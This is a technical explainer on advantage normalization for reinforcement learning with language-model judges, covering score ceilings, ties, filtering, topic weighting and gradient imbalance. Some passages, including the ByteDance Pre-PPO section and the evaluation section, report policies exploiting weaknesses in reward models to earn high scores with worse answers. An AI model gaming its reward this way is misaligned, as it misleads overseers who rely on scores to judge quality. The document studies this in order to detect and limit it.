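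### How often judges reach the limit

In the mathematics tests in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Qwen judges scored most solutions near 10, while GPT-OSS judges used more of the scale. Each of the two Qwen judges gave 53 percent of wrong solutions an above-average score for their problem. A score ceiling can produce this, because a few low scores pull the mean down and leave most solutions above it. In a response group, those wrong solutions would get positive advantages.

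The Qwen judges could still rank solutions despite the ceiling. In the study's pairs of correct and wrong solutions, the larger Qwen judge favored the correct one 69.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 69.0 and 71.4 percent for the two GPT-OSS judges. These results use 64 calls per solution, so a single call might separate the solutions less well.

Yang and colleagues' translation study measured how often a judge gives the highest possible score. Across seven datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it to 28 to 64 percent of translations when scoring them separately and 22 to 40 percent when it read each group together. For DeepSeek-R1, reading the translations together reduced the range from 19–47 percent to 3–13 percent. Some top scores are harmless, since most groups had two to four translations, with an average of about 3.4, and giving a top score only to the best one in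 each group would produce a share of about 29 percent.

They also used a trained judge that scored each translation separately to provide the reward for GRPO. Its scores rose quickly and leveled off near the maximum early in training, which would have looked like success. Translation from Chinese into English did improve, but an independent judge's average score for translation from English into seven other languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2 out of 100. The policy often wrote English instead of the requested language. A ceiling alone doesn't explain this failure, since a Bradley–Terry reward model also led to answers in the wrong language, though with a much smaller drop in quality.

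A judge that gives every response the same score can also drop out of a reward with several parts. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, study a policy that writes reasoning for a second, fixed model to use. Half the reward is for the second model's success. The other half is the judge's score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. If the judge gives every response the same score c, then

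expected reward = 0.5 × qᵢ + 0.5 × c × (qᵢ − q₀) = 0.5 × (1 + c) × qᵢ − 0.5 × c × q₀

Here qᵢ is the success rate with response i and q₀ is the success rate without reasoning. The last term is the same for the whole group, so the judge doesn't affect the ranking of responses, which depends only on the second model's success rate. If the judge's score were the entire reward, every advantage would be zero.

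Han and colleagues say that a nearly constant judge score has about the same effect. This doesn't hold under group scaling when all the responses help the second model equally, because the scaling enlarges any tiny differences in the judge's scores, as it did with the small prediction bonus in ALFWorld.

### Ratings against true-or-false verdicts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a finer scale reduces ties and improves training. They measured the tie rate and *group uniformity*, the share of response groups in which every response has the same score (zero-spread groups).

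For example, if six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 53.6 percent. The group's spread is still above zero, so the policy can still learn from it.

The judge checked each rubric criterion separately and gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. With true-or-false verdicts, two responses that meet every criterion get the same top reward, even if one meets them much more fully. With 0-to-10 ratings, the judge can give partial credit.

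The researchers trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. They used two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each trained policy on two test sets per subject, which gave 16 comparisons between ratings and verdicts.

Ratings led to a better average test score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, they did better in seven of eight, and the average gain across all eight was 1.1 points out of 100. With the weaker judge, they did better in only three of eight, and the average gain was about 0.4 points. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the consistency with the stronger judge is better evidence than any single result.

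Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and reduced the share of zero-spread groups in seven. Accuracy, measured against labels from three stronger models, rose in three of four settings with the weaker judge but fell in all four with the stronger judge. The better training results came mostly from the stronger judge, despite its lower measured accuracy with ratings.

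The accuracy figures are not quite comparable, though. If the judge gives a criterion 7 and the reference rating is 9, the measure counts this as 80 percent agreement, whereas it would count 100 percent if both ratings were "true". Some of the apparent loss in accuracy may therefore come from asking for a more precise answer.

Fewer ties may not fully explain the better training either. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts on the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's medical answers, with or without a written critique. Leaving out the critique raised the tie rate from 34.8 to 69.4 percent and the share of zero-spread groups from 6.2 to 38.8 percent, measured over the first 80 steps of one run. Yet the policy trained without critiques scored almost the same as the one trained with them, 26.2 versus 26.1 on one test set and 32.3 versus 32.1 on the other. Training can evidently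 work even when many groups provide no signal, probably because the remaining groups provide enough.

Ties that come from leniency may be more harmful. When the weaker judge checked all of a response's criteria in one call instead of separately, it was more likely to mark them as met. On science questions, the share of zero-spread groups rose from 4.7 to 25.3 percent for one policy and from 2.6 to 33.8 percent for the other. Test scores fell in three of the four science comparisons. Checking the criteria together also made verdicts less accurate in most settings, so the extra ties may not have caused the decline.

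### Dropping and replacing zero-spread groups

A group whose answers all get the same score uses computing time without helping the policy learn. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, handles this with *dynamic sampling*, which drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.

This makes sense when a program checks the answers, because a group of correct answers shows that the policy can already solve the problem. Four 10s from a generous judge are much weaker evidence of that, since the responses may still differ and the policy may still have a lot to learn.

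When a judge assigns the scores, its leniency therefore partly determines which prompts the policy trains on. Suppose emails and proofs have the same distribution of true quality, and the judge is one point more generous with emails than in the running example.

| True quality | Chance | Email score | Proof score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 9 | 1 |
| Middle | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| High | 25% | 10, cut off from 11 | 3 |

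For groups of four, the probability of zero spread is

emails: 0.25⁴ + 0.75⁴ = 32%

proofs: 0.25⁴ + 0.5⁴ + 0.25⁴ = 7%

If the training set has equal numbers of email and proof prompts, the final batch will contain 42 percent emails and 58 percent proofs. If the judge scores emails another point higher, every email will score 10 and the batch will contain only proofs.

The dropped email groups would have had zero advantages anyway, so the filter doesn't create this imbalance. But their places are filled by other prompts, mostly proofs, and because the batch is still full, it's easy to miss that some email prompts have stopped contributing. A developer should record each dropped group and whether its scores were tied at the top of the scale, at the bottom or somewhere in between.

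The filter can also keep the wrong groups. If four summaries are equally good but noise gives one of them an 8 and the others a 7, the group stays in the batch. Averaging several judge calls makes exact ties rarer, so the filter drops fewer groups even if the remaining differences are only noise. Requiring a minimum standard deviation would remove some of these groups, but it would also remove prompts on which the judge uses only a small part of its scale.

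### Remedies for ties

Ties in the middle of the scale usually come from rounding, and finer scores can break them. Ties at the top may also occur because responses of different quality have all reached the maximum score. Separating those responses requires a harder standard or a direct comparison between them.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Can it separate responses that deserve more than the top score? | Evidence |
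|---|---|---|---|
| Finer scale | Almost none | No | Better training in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Expected score | Access to the judge's probabilities | Barely | Mathematical argument |
| Averaged calls | One more judge call per repeat | Barely | Far fewer ties, slightly better selection |
| Harder criteria | Rewriting the rubrics | Yes | Arithmetic only |
| Direct comparison | Many short calls or one long call | Yes | Mixed results in selection and ranking tests |

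A **finer scale** is the easiest option to try, but judges may use only a few of its scores. In Landesberg's audit, GPT-5 used about 20 different scores, yet 66.5 percent of pairs tied. If it had chosen among those scores at random, with equal probability, only about 5 percent would have tied. Most of the ties therefore occurred because GPT-5 gave similar responses the same few scores, and adding more numbers to the scale might not change that.

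An **expected score** weights each possible score by its probability, so it uses information that the single most likely score ignores. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different probabilities can produce the same most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60 percent chance of a 10 and a 40 percent chance of a 9, and gives another a 90 percent chance of a 10 and a 10 percent chance of a 9. The most likely score is 10 for both responses, but their expected scores are 9.6 and 9.9.

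Computing an expected score from the judge's probabilities takes only one call per response, although some commercial judges don't provide those probabilities. The expected score may help less if the judge writes a critique first, because the critique can determine the score before the judge writes it. If the judge puts almost all its probability on 10 for both responses, their expected scores will still be nearly equal.

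**Averaging repeated calls** takes more compute. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the average of eight calls was typically within half a point of the average of 64 calls on a ten-point scale. That may be precise enough to separate a 5 from an 8, but not to separate two responses that both score nearly 10. In Landesberg's audit, averaging improved selection only slightly.

Noise can make averaging repeated calls slightly useful even at the ceiling. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the judge doesn't round its scores. A response that deserves exactly 10 will average about 9.76, because noise can lower its score but not raise it. One that deserves 11 will average 9.99, and one that deserves 12 will average 10.00. Ten calls would usually separate the first response from the other two, but separating those two would take a huge number of calls.

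**Harder criteria** reduce ties at the top of the scale. If 95 percent of emails meet the criterion "apologizes", all eight emails in a group will meet it 66 percent of the time. If only half meet "apologizes for the specific mistake and gives the refund date", all eight will get the same verdict less than 1 percent of the time. A criterion separates responses best when about half of them meet it. The new criterion must also measure something that matters, or the policy will learn to satisfy an arbitrary test.

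Rubrics may need revision as the policy improves, since a criterion that half the responses meet today may be easy later. A new rubric changes the judge's offset, so average scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. The judge must score all the responses in a group with the same version of the rubric.

Direct comparison doesn't depend on an absolute scale, so it can separate two responses that both deserve more than a 10. It recovered many hidden preferences in Landesberg's audit, though not in every test. A developer could limit the number of comparisons by comparing only the responses that tie for the top score. The judge should see each pair in both orders, and if its answer changes with the order, keeping the tie is safer than picking a winner.

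Yang and colleagues' judge reads the whole group at once, so it needs no pairwise calls. They warn that its rankings may get worse for groups much larger than the ones it was trained on, which had at most four translations. Its scores are comparable only within a group, so a developer also needs an absolute score to recognize groups in which every response is bad.

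## Finding and correcting the topics that dominate the update

The choice of normalization also determines how much each topic contributes to training. If code reviews make up most of every update, the policy learns mainly about code reviews, and its emails and proofs may improve slowly or get worse. A rough way to find a dominant topic is to calculate each topic's share of the batch's summed squared advantages.

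The table gives the percentages for the running example, where each topic has one prompt. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Method | A: Emails | B: Proofs | C: Code reviews | D: Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the batch mean | 32 | 45 | 17 | 7 |
| Subtract the group mean, with or without dividing by a batch standard deviation | 8 | 8 | 81 | 3 |
| Also divide by the group standard deviation | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
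| Also divide by the group standard deviation plus 0.5 | 22 | 22 | 43 | 14 |
| Convert to ranks | 26 | 26 | 29 | 18 |

With the batch mean as baseline, emails and proofs make up about three quarters of the total, because the judge is generous with emails and strict with proofs. The distance between the emails' mean and the batch mean accounts for 95 percent of the emails' squared advantages. Subtracting group means removes this part and leaves

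topic's sum of squared advantages = number of responses × average group variance

A topic can then dominate only by having more responses or more widely spread scores. The leniency offset no longer matters, but a lenient judge can still reduce a topic's spread by pushing scores up against the ceiling. If the judge became one point more generous with emails, their share of the update without division would fall from 8 to 3 percent. The judge can also increase the spread. If it doubled the gaps between the proofs' scores, their share would rise from 8 to 26 percent.

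A large share isn't always a fault, since the code reviews may really differ more in quality than the emails do. But a developer should know about an 81 percent share and have a reason to accept it.

### Cutoffs on raw scores

Leniency offsets have their full effect when an algorithm applies one cutoff to every topic. In *rejection sampling*, for example, the developer keeps only high-scoring responses and trains the policy to imitate them. A cutoff of 8 in the running example keeps all four emails, no proofs, one code review and one summary. Two thirds of the new training data would be emails, including the worst one, and even the best proof would be excluded.

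Measuring scores from the group mean helps only partly. A rule that keeps responses at least one point above their group mean keeps one email, one proof, two code reviews and no summaries, so it now favors topics with a wide spread of scores. Keeping the best response in each group represents every prompt equally, but it keeps a response even when all four are bad.

### Prompt selection at ByteDance

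The same problem arises when developers use scores to choose prompts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance dealt with it. The company had added five million new prompts to its original one million, but the trained model's overall test score stayed at 37.7.

Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. About 90 percent of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the responses, they found that many high-scoring ones exploited weaknesses in the reward model and were worse than the references. This exploitation was more common and more severe at higher scores.

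They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10 percent of the new prompts and combined them with the original million, a method they call Pre-PPO. Because scores were distributed differently across domains, they normalized the scores within each domain before selecting prompts.

Suppose a training set has 100 email prompts with mean scores between 8 and 10, and 100 proof prompts with mean scores between 1 and 3. The lowest 10 percent by raw score would be 20 prompts, all of them proofs. Selecting the lowest 10 percent within each domain gives 10 of each. This removes differences in judge leniency between the domains, but also any real difference in difficulty.

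With a model of about 150 billion parameters, Pre-PPO scored 35.1 overall on the harder of two test sets, compared with 34.0 for training on the original prompts alone. With a model of about 25 billion parameters, the two methods performed similarly for 2,000 steps, then Pre-PPO kept improving while the baseline leveled off. Keeping 20 or 50 percent of the new prompts instead of 10 percent made the results worse.

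These results support selecting low-scoring prompts, at least with a reward model that the policy can exploit. They don't show how much the domain normalization contributed, because Shen and colleagues report no run without it. Some of the lowest-scoring prompts in a domain may have wrong reference answers or faulty rubrics, so a developer should read a sample before training on them.

### Equal advantages can have unequal influence

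The share of the update counts only the advantages, but the actual update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the response's log-probability. These gradients may be larger or more consistent for some topics than for others.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, a study from Meta. They used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model on two task mixtures. The first combined programming problems, a number game, questions about financial reports, and competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The second combined MATH with a harder mathematics set and basic arithmetic. Each batch drew from all tasks with equal probability.

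In the first mixture, the squared length of the average gradient was up to 15 times as large for programming as for MATH. In the second, it was up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the other tasks. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as long, as if that task had a learning rate 5.7 times as high.

The tasks with large gradients weren't the fastest to improve. The researchers measured improvement at a given point as the average reward over the steps after it minus the average over the steps before it. Programming had one of the lowest gains in its mixture, and arithmetic had the lowest in its mixture after the first half of training.

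The size of the advantages didn't explain the imbalance either. Within a task, larger absolute advantages usually went with larger gradients, but the same absolute advantage went with a much larger gradient on the financial questions than on MATH. Average reward, prompt length and response length showed no consistent relationship with gradient size across tasks.

Wu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. For an objective that satisfies two standard conditions in optimization theory,

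2μ ≤ squared gradient length / remaining improvement ≤ 2β

Here μ and β describe the curvature of the task's objective. Within one task, the squared gradient should therefore shrink roughly in proportion to the remaining room for improvement. Two tasks with different values of μ and β can have the same room for improvement but very different gradients. Whether language-model training satisfies the two conditions is unclear. Another possible cause, which the study doesn't test, is that correct answers to arithmetic problems resemble one another, so their gradients add up instead of canceling.

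In another experiment, the researchers sampled more often from tasks with large gradients. Average accuracy fell in five of six combinations of model and mixture, by 3.7 points in the worst case. They conclude only that a large gradient is a poor guide to where training will help most. They didn't test shrinking the large gradients, so the study doesn't show that doing so would improve the policy.

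All the rewards came from fixed rules: 0 for the wrong format, 0.1 for the right format with a wrong answer, and 1 for a correct answer. The imbalance therefore arose without any judge noise or leniency. With a judge, differences in score spread could add to it or offset it. Suppose dividing by the group standard deviation gives each of the four prompts in the running example 25 percent of the squared advantages, but the squared gradient per unit of squared advantage is 15 times as large for code reviews as for the others. Code reviews would then contribute 83 percent of the summed squared gradients, about the same as their share of the squared advantages before the division.

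### One scale per topic

A common correction is to divide all the advantages in a topic by the same number. This gives topics similar weight while preserving differences between prompts within a topic. Dividing by the group standard deviation removes those differences.

Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, used this method to train a policy on nine types of task involving long documents. Their scale for a topic is

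topic scale = √(average group variance over the topic's prompts)

Suppose a batch contains the code reviews that scored 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a second code review prompt whose responses scored 8, 9, 9 and 10. The group variances are 5 and 0.5, which average 2.75, so the topic scale is √2.75, or 1.66. The best responses are 3 points and 1 point above their group means, and their advantages of 1.81 and 0.60 keep that three-to-one ratio. The topic's squared advantages add up to 8, the number of responses, as they would for any other topic with two prompts.

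Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OneThinker*, calculate the topic's standard deviation from all its scores together, regardless of prompt. In this example, that adds the variance between the two group means, which is 4, and raises the scale to √6.75, or 2.60. Every advantage in the topic then becomes 36 percent smaller. More generally, with this version

average squared advantage in a topic = within-prompt share of the topic's score variance

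A topic with 60 percent of its variance between prompts would get half as much weight per response as a topic with 20 percent. Differences in the judge's leniency between prompts in the same topic can therefore reduce that topic's influence. Lv and colleagues similarly object that pooling all the scores mixes differences in difficulty with differences in scale. Their formula is safer for judge scores.

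However, the evidence from training is stronger for the pooled version. Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on image and video tasks. Fixed rules scored most responses, and a reward model scored captions and open-ended answers. The table compares three runs that differ in the reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | GRPO (group standard deviation) | Dr. GRPO (no division) | Pooled topic scale |
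|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Finding a moment in a video | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Finding an object in an image | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
| Finding an object and moment in a video | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking an object | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Outlining an object | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

The topic scale beat the better alternative on all six tasks, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. Feng and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

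Lv and colleagues' results are weaker. They measured imbalance across the nine task types by calculating the average absolute advantage for each type, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. The imbalance was 0.54 when advantages were not divided by any scale, 0.34 when they were divided by the group standard deviation, and 0.18 when they were divided by the topic scale. But the average score on six benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 63.0, and the score on one of them fell by 2 points.

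That run also gave extra weight to successful responses on hard prompts, and no run used the topic scale alone. The result also depended on a setting for estimating difficulty. With two of the four values the researchers tried, the averages were 61.3 and 61.5, below ordinary GRPO. The small gain is therefore little evidence for the topic scale itself.

*AgentRL* (2025), which describes a framework for training agents on several tasks at once, reports that performance dropped clearly without normalization by task. The model learned some tasks faster than others, and performance fluctuated. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this kind of normalization equalizes the scale but does not account for how far the policy has progressed on each task.

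These studies also disagree about which topics dominate without division. Feng and colleagues say tasks with right-or-wrong rewards dominate, while Lv and colleagues say tasks with graded metrics do. Among rewards between 0 and 1 with the same average, right-or-wrong rewards have the largest possible variance, but that variance is small if the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Measuring each topic's share of the update is therefore better than guessing it from the type of reward.

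### Risks of a topic scale

Dividing by a topic scale increases the influence of every topic with narrowly spread scores, whatever the reason. If the policy's thank-you notes are almost equally good, most of the variation in their scores may be noise. Li and colleagues' objection to dividing by a small group standard deviation then applies to the whole topic. Setting a floor on the topic scale at the level of the judge's noise limits how much the division amplifies that noise.

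Score ceilings create another problem. Suppose a batch has ten email prompts with four responses each, and every response scores 10 except one, which scores 9. The average group variance is 0.019 and the topic scale is 0.14, so the response that scored 9 gets an advantage of −5.5. Dividing by its group standard deviation would give −1.7. The topic scale gives one group the weight of all ten, even though the judge may have marked down that email for no good reason.

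Topics with few prompts are also hard to correct. Only 120 of the 22,965 prompts in Lv and colleagues' full dataset ask for a summary, so a random batch of 128 contains fewer than one on average. When a batch contains exactly one prompt from a topic, the topic scale equals the group standard deviation, and the method has no effect.

A running average over many batches is steadier. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses one when a model learns several tasks in sequence. Near the end of a task, most responses earn similar rewards, so a single batch's standard deviation becomes small and inflates the advantages. The running average prevents abrupt changes in scale, including when the next task begins.

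The average lags behind changes in the scores. Feng and colleagues keep 99 percent of the old average at each step, so the old value still has half its weight after 69 steps. If the developer replaces the judge or changes the rubric, restarting the average from a sample of new scores is better than waiting for it to adjust. Feng and colleagues also limit advantages to between −5 and 5 early in training, before the average has settled.

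### Weights and caps

A developer can also set the shares directly. To change a topic's share from its current value to a target, multiply its advantages by

weight = √(target share / current share)

To give every topic in the running example 25 percent of the mean-subtracted update, the weights must be 1.76 for emails and proofs, 0.56 for code reviews and 2.87 for summaries. With one prompt per topic, these are the same relative weights as dividing by the group standard deviation would give, so they amplify the noise in the summary scores just as much.

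A *cap* avoids this because it scales down only the dominant topics. Multiplying the code reviews' advantages by 0.40 and leaving the others unchanged limits the code reviews to 40 percent. The emails and proofs then have 25 percent each and the summaries have 9 percent. The sum of squared advantages falls by about two thirds, so the developer may need to raise the learning rate or the overall scale of the advantages. For most judge scores, a cap is a sensible first correction because it limits domination without assuming that narrow scores are reliable.

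Some methods set topic weights by difficulty. *QoQ-Med* (2025) trains a medical model on several kinds of data and scales rewards to emphasize rare domains and difficult questions. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) shifts training toward the tasks where the model performs worst. On three reasoning tasks, it reached its targets for worst-task accuracy in half as many steps as the baselines.

Applying such methods to raw judge scores would reintroduce the effect of judge leniency, as applying HA-DW would. Difficulty weights need to be based on trusted labels or on scores corrected for the judge's leniency on each topic.

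Changing one topic's weight can also affect performance on the others. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) finds that training on one domain can help some domains and harm others. When Feng and colleagues removed the training data for finding moments in videos, the model's tracking score fell from 73.0 to 67.2. Reducing a dominant topic's weight could therefore lower performance on another, so it is worth testing the new weights in a short run first.

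### Topic quotas

A *quota* fixes the number of prompts from each topic in a batch. It is useful when the algorithm discards zero-spread groups, because topics with many such groups would otherwise make up too little of the batch. *Multi-Task GRPO* found that these topics were often well below their intended weights, and it uses a sampler that restores the intended proportions.

In the earlier example, discarding zero-spread groups left a batch with 42 percent emails and 58 percent proofs. To restore equal numbers, the sampler would have to generate about 1.5 email groups for each one it keeps, compared with 1.1 for proofs. If the judge gave every email a 10, the sampler could never fill the email quota, so it needs a limit on attempts. Reaching that limit is a sign that the email rubric is too easy.

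Equal numbers of prompts can still give unequal influence if the algorithm averages over tokens. *RM-OPD* (2026) addresses this problem in the training of judge models, where the length of a judgment varies by domain. It multiplies each token's advantage by

target share for the domain / domain's observed share of tokens

Suppose each email has 200 tokens and each proof has 800. With equal numbers of responses, emails supply 20 percent of the tokens. Multiplying the loss on each email token by 2.5 and on each proof token by 0.625 gives each topic half the total weight. The two topics' average losses per token then count equally, but their advantages and gradients can still differ in size.

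### Balancing the gradients

The most direct correction is to calculate a separate gradient for each topic and shrink the large ones before adding them together. Wu and colleagues call for such methods and point to earlier work in other areas of machine learning, but they don't test any.

Scaling every topic's gradient to the same length would amplify noise, because once the policy has mastered a topic, its true gradient is close to zero and the measured gradient is mostly noise. Limiting the largest gradients without enlarging the small ones is safer. Handling topics separately also takes extra memory, since the program must store a gradient for each topic until it can combine them.

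### Testing the code on saved scores

Two tests can show whether the normalization code works as intended. Both use a saved batch of scores and need no new training or judge calls.

A developer can test for the effect of leniency by adding a constant to every score in one topic, such as 3 points for the proofs in the running example, and recalculating all the advantages. If the code subtracts group means and does not otherwise depend on raw scores, the advantages should not change.

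- If the proofs' share falls from 45 to 17 percent, the code is using the batch mean as the baseline.
- If all the advantages in the batch grow by 39 percent, the code is dividing by the standard deviation of the raw scores.
- If the selection of prompts or responses changes, a filter is comparing raw scores across topics.

The shifted scores must stay within the judge's scale, because some programs clip scores that exceed it.

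Doubling the distance of another topic's scores from their group mean tests whether spread affects that topic's share of the update. For the summaries, this changes 7, 7, 7 and 8 to 6.75, 6.75, 6.75 and 8.75. The summaries' share of the update should stay at 25 percent with the group standard deviation and at 18 percent with ranks. The share should rise from 3 to 11 percent if the code only subtracts the mean, and from 14 to 23 percent with a floor of 0.5. If the share changes when the code is supposed to divide by the group standard deviation, the division may be switched off or the constant in the denominator may be too large for the scores.

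### Monitoring topics during training

The training log should record each topic's share of the update, number of prompts, number of tokens and mean raw score. It should also record each topic's tie rate and share of zero-spread groups, the two measures from Zhang and colleagues. A single batch may contain only a few prompts from a topic, so averages over 50 or 100 steps are more informative.

Gradient size takes more care to measure. Wu and colleagues show that if B is the number of samples, then

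expected squared length of measured gradient = squared length of true gradient + total noise variance / B

The noise term is large because a language model has so many parameters, and this noise makes topics with few samples seem to have larger gradients. To remove it, the researchers split the batch in half, calculated a gradient from each half and took the dot product of the two. Independent noise cancels on average, so the expected dot product is the squared length of the true gradient. All the responses to one prompt should go into the same half, because their advantages share a group mean. Individual estimates can be negative, so the researchers averaged them over many steps. They saved computation by using only the gradient for the model's last attention block.

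Several patterns in the log suggest a specific problem.

| Pattern | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A topic's share falls toward zero while its mean score approaches 10 | Score ceiling | Count ties at the top score |
| A topic has fewer prompts than planned | The filter is discarding its zero-spread groups | Compare the prompts sampled with the prompts kept |
| A topic has a large share but closely spread scores | Division is enlarging noise | Score the same responses again |
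| A topic has an ordinary share but a very large gradient | Gradient imbalance | Halve the topic's weight in a short run |
| All the shares change suddenly | A new judge, rubric or mix of prompts | Rescore a fixed set of old responses |

### Evaluating each topic separately

To tell whether the policy is getting better, which none of these measurements shows, a developer needs a fixed set of test prompts for each topic and a second judge not used in training, preferably from a different model family. The useful figure is the change in each topic's score since training began, because the second judge has its own leniency offsets. If the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 prompts per topic give a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.3 points.

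If the training judge's scores rise on a topic but the second judge's scores stay level, the policy may be exploiting the training judge or learning from noise. If a topic with a small share of the update gets worse while a dominant topic improves, the dominant topic may be causing the decline. A short run that caps the dominant topic's share can test this. If every topic improves at a similar rate, unequal shares are probably harmless.

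An average over all topics can hide a failure in one of them, such as the collapse in translation from English that Yang and colleagues observed. Two judges can also share a preference, such as for longer answers. People should therefore rate a sample from each topic, starting with the topics that have the largest shares of the update and those where the judges disagree.
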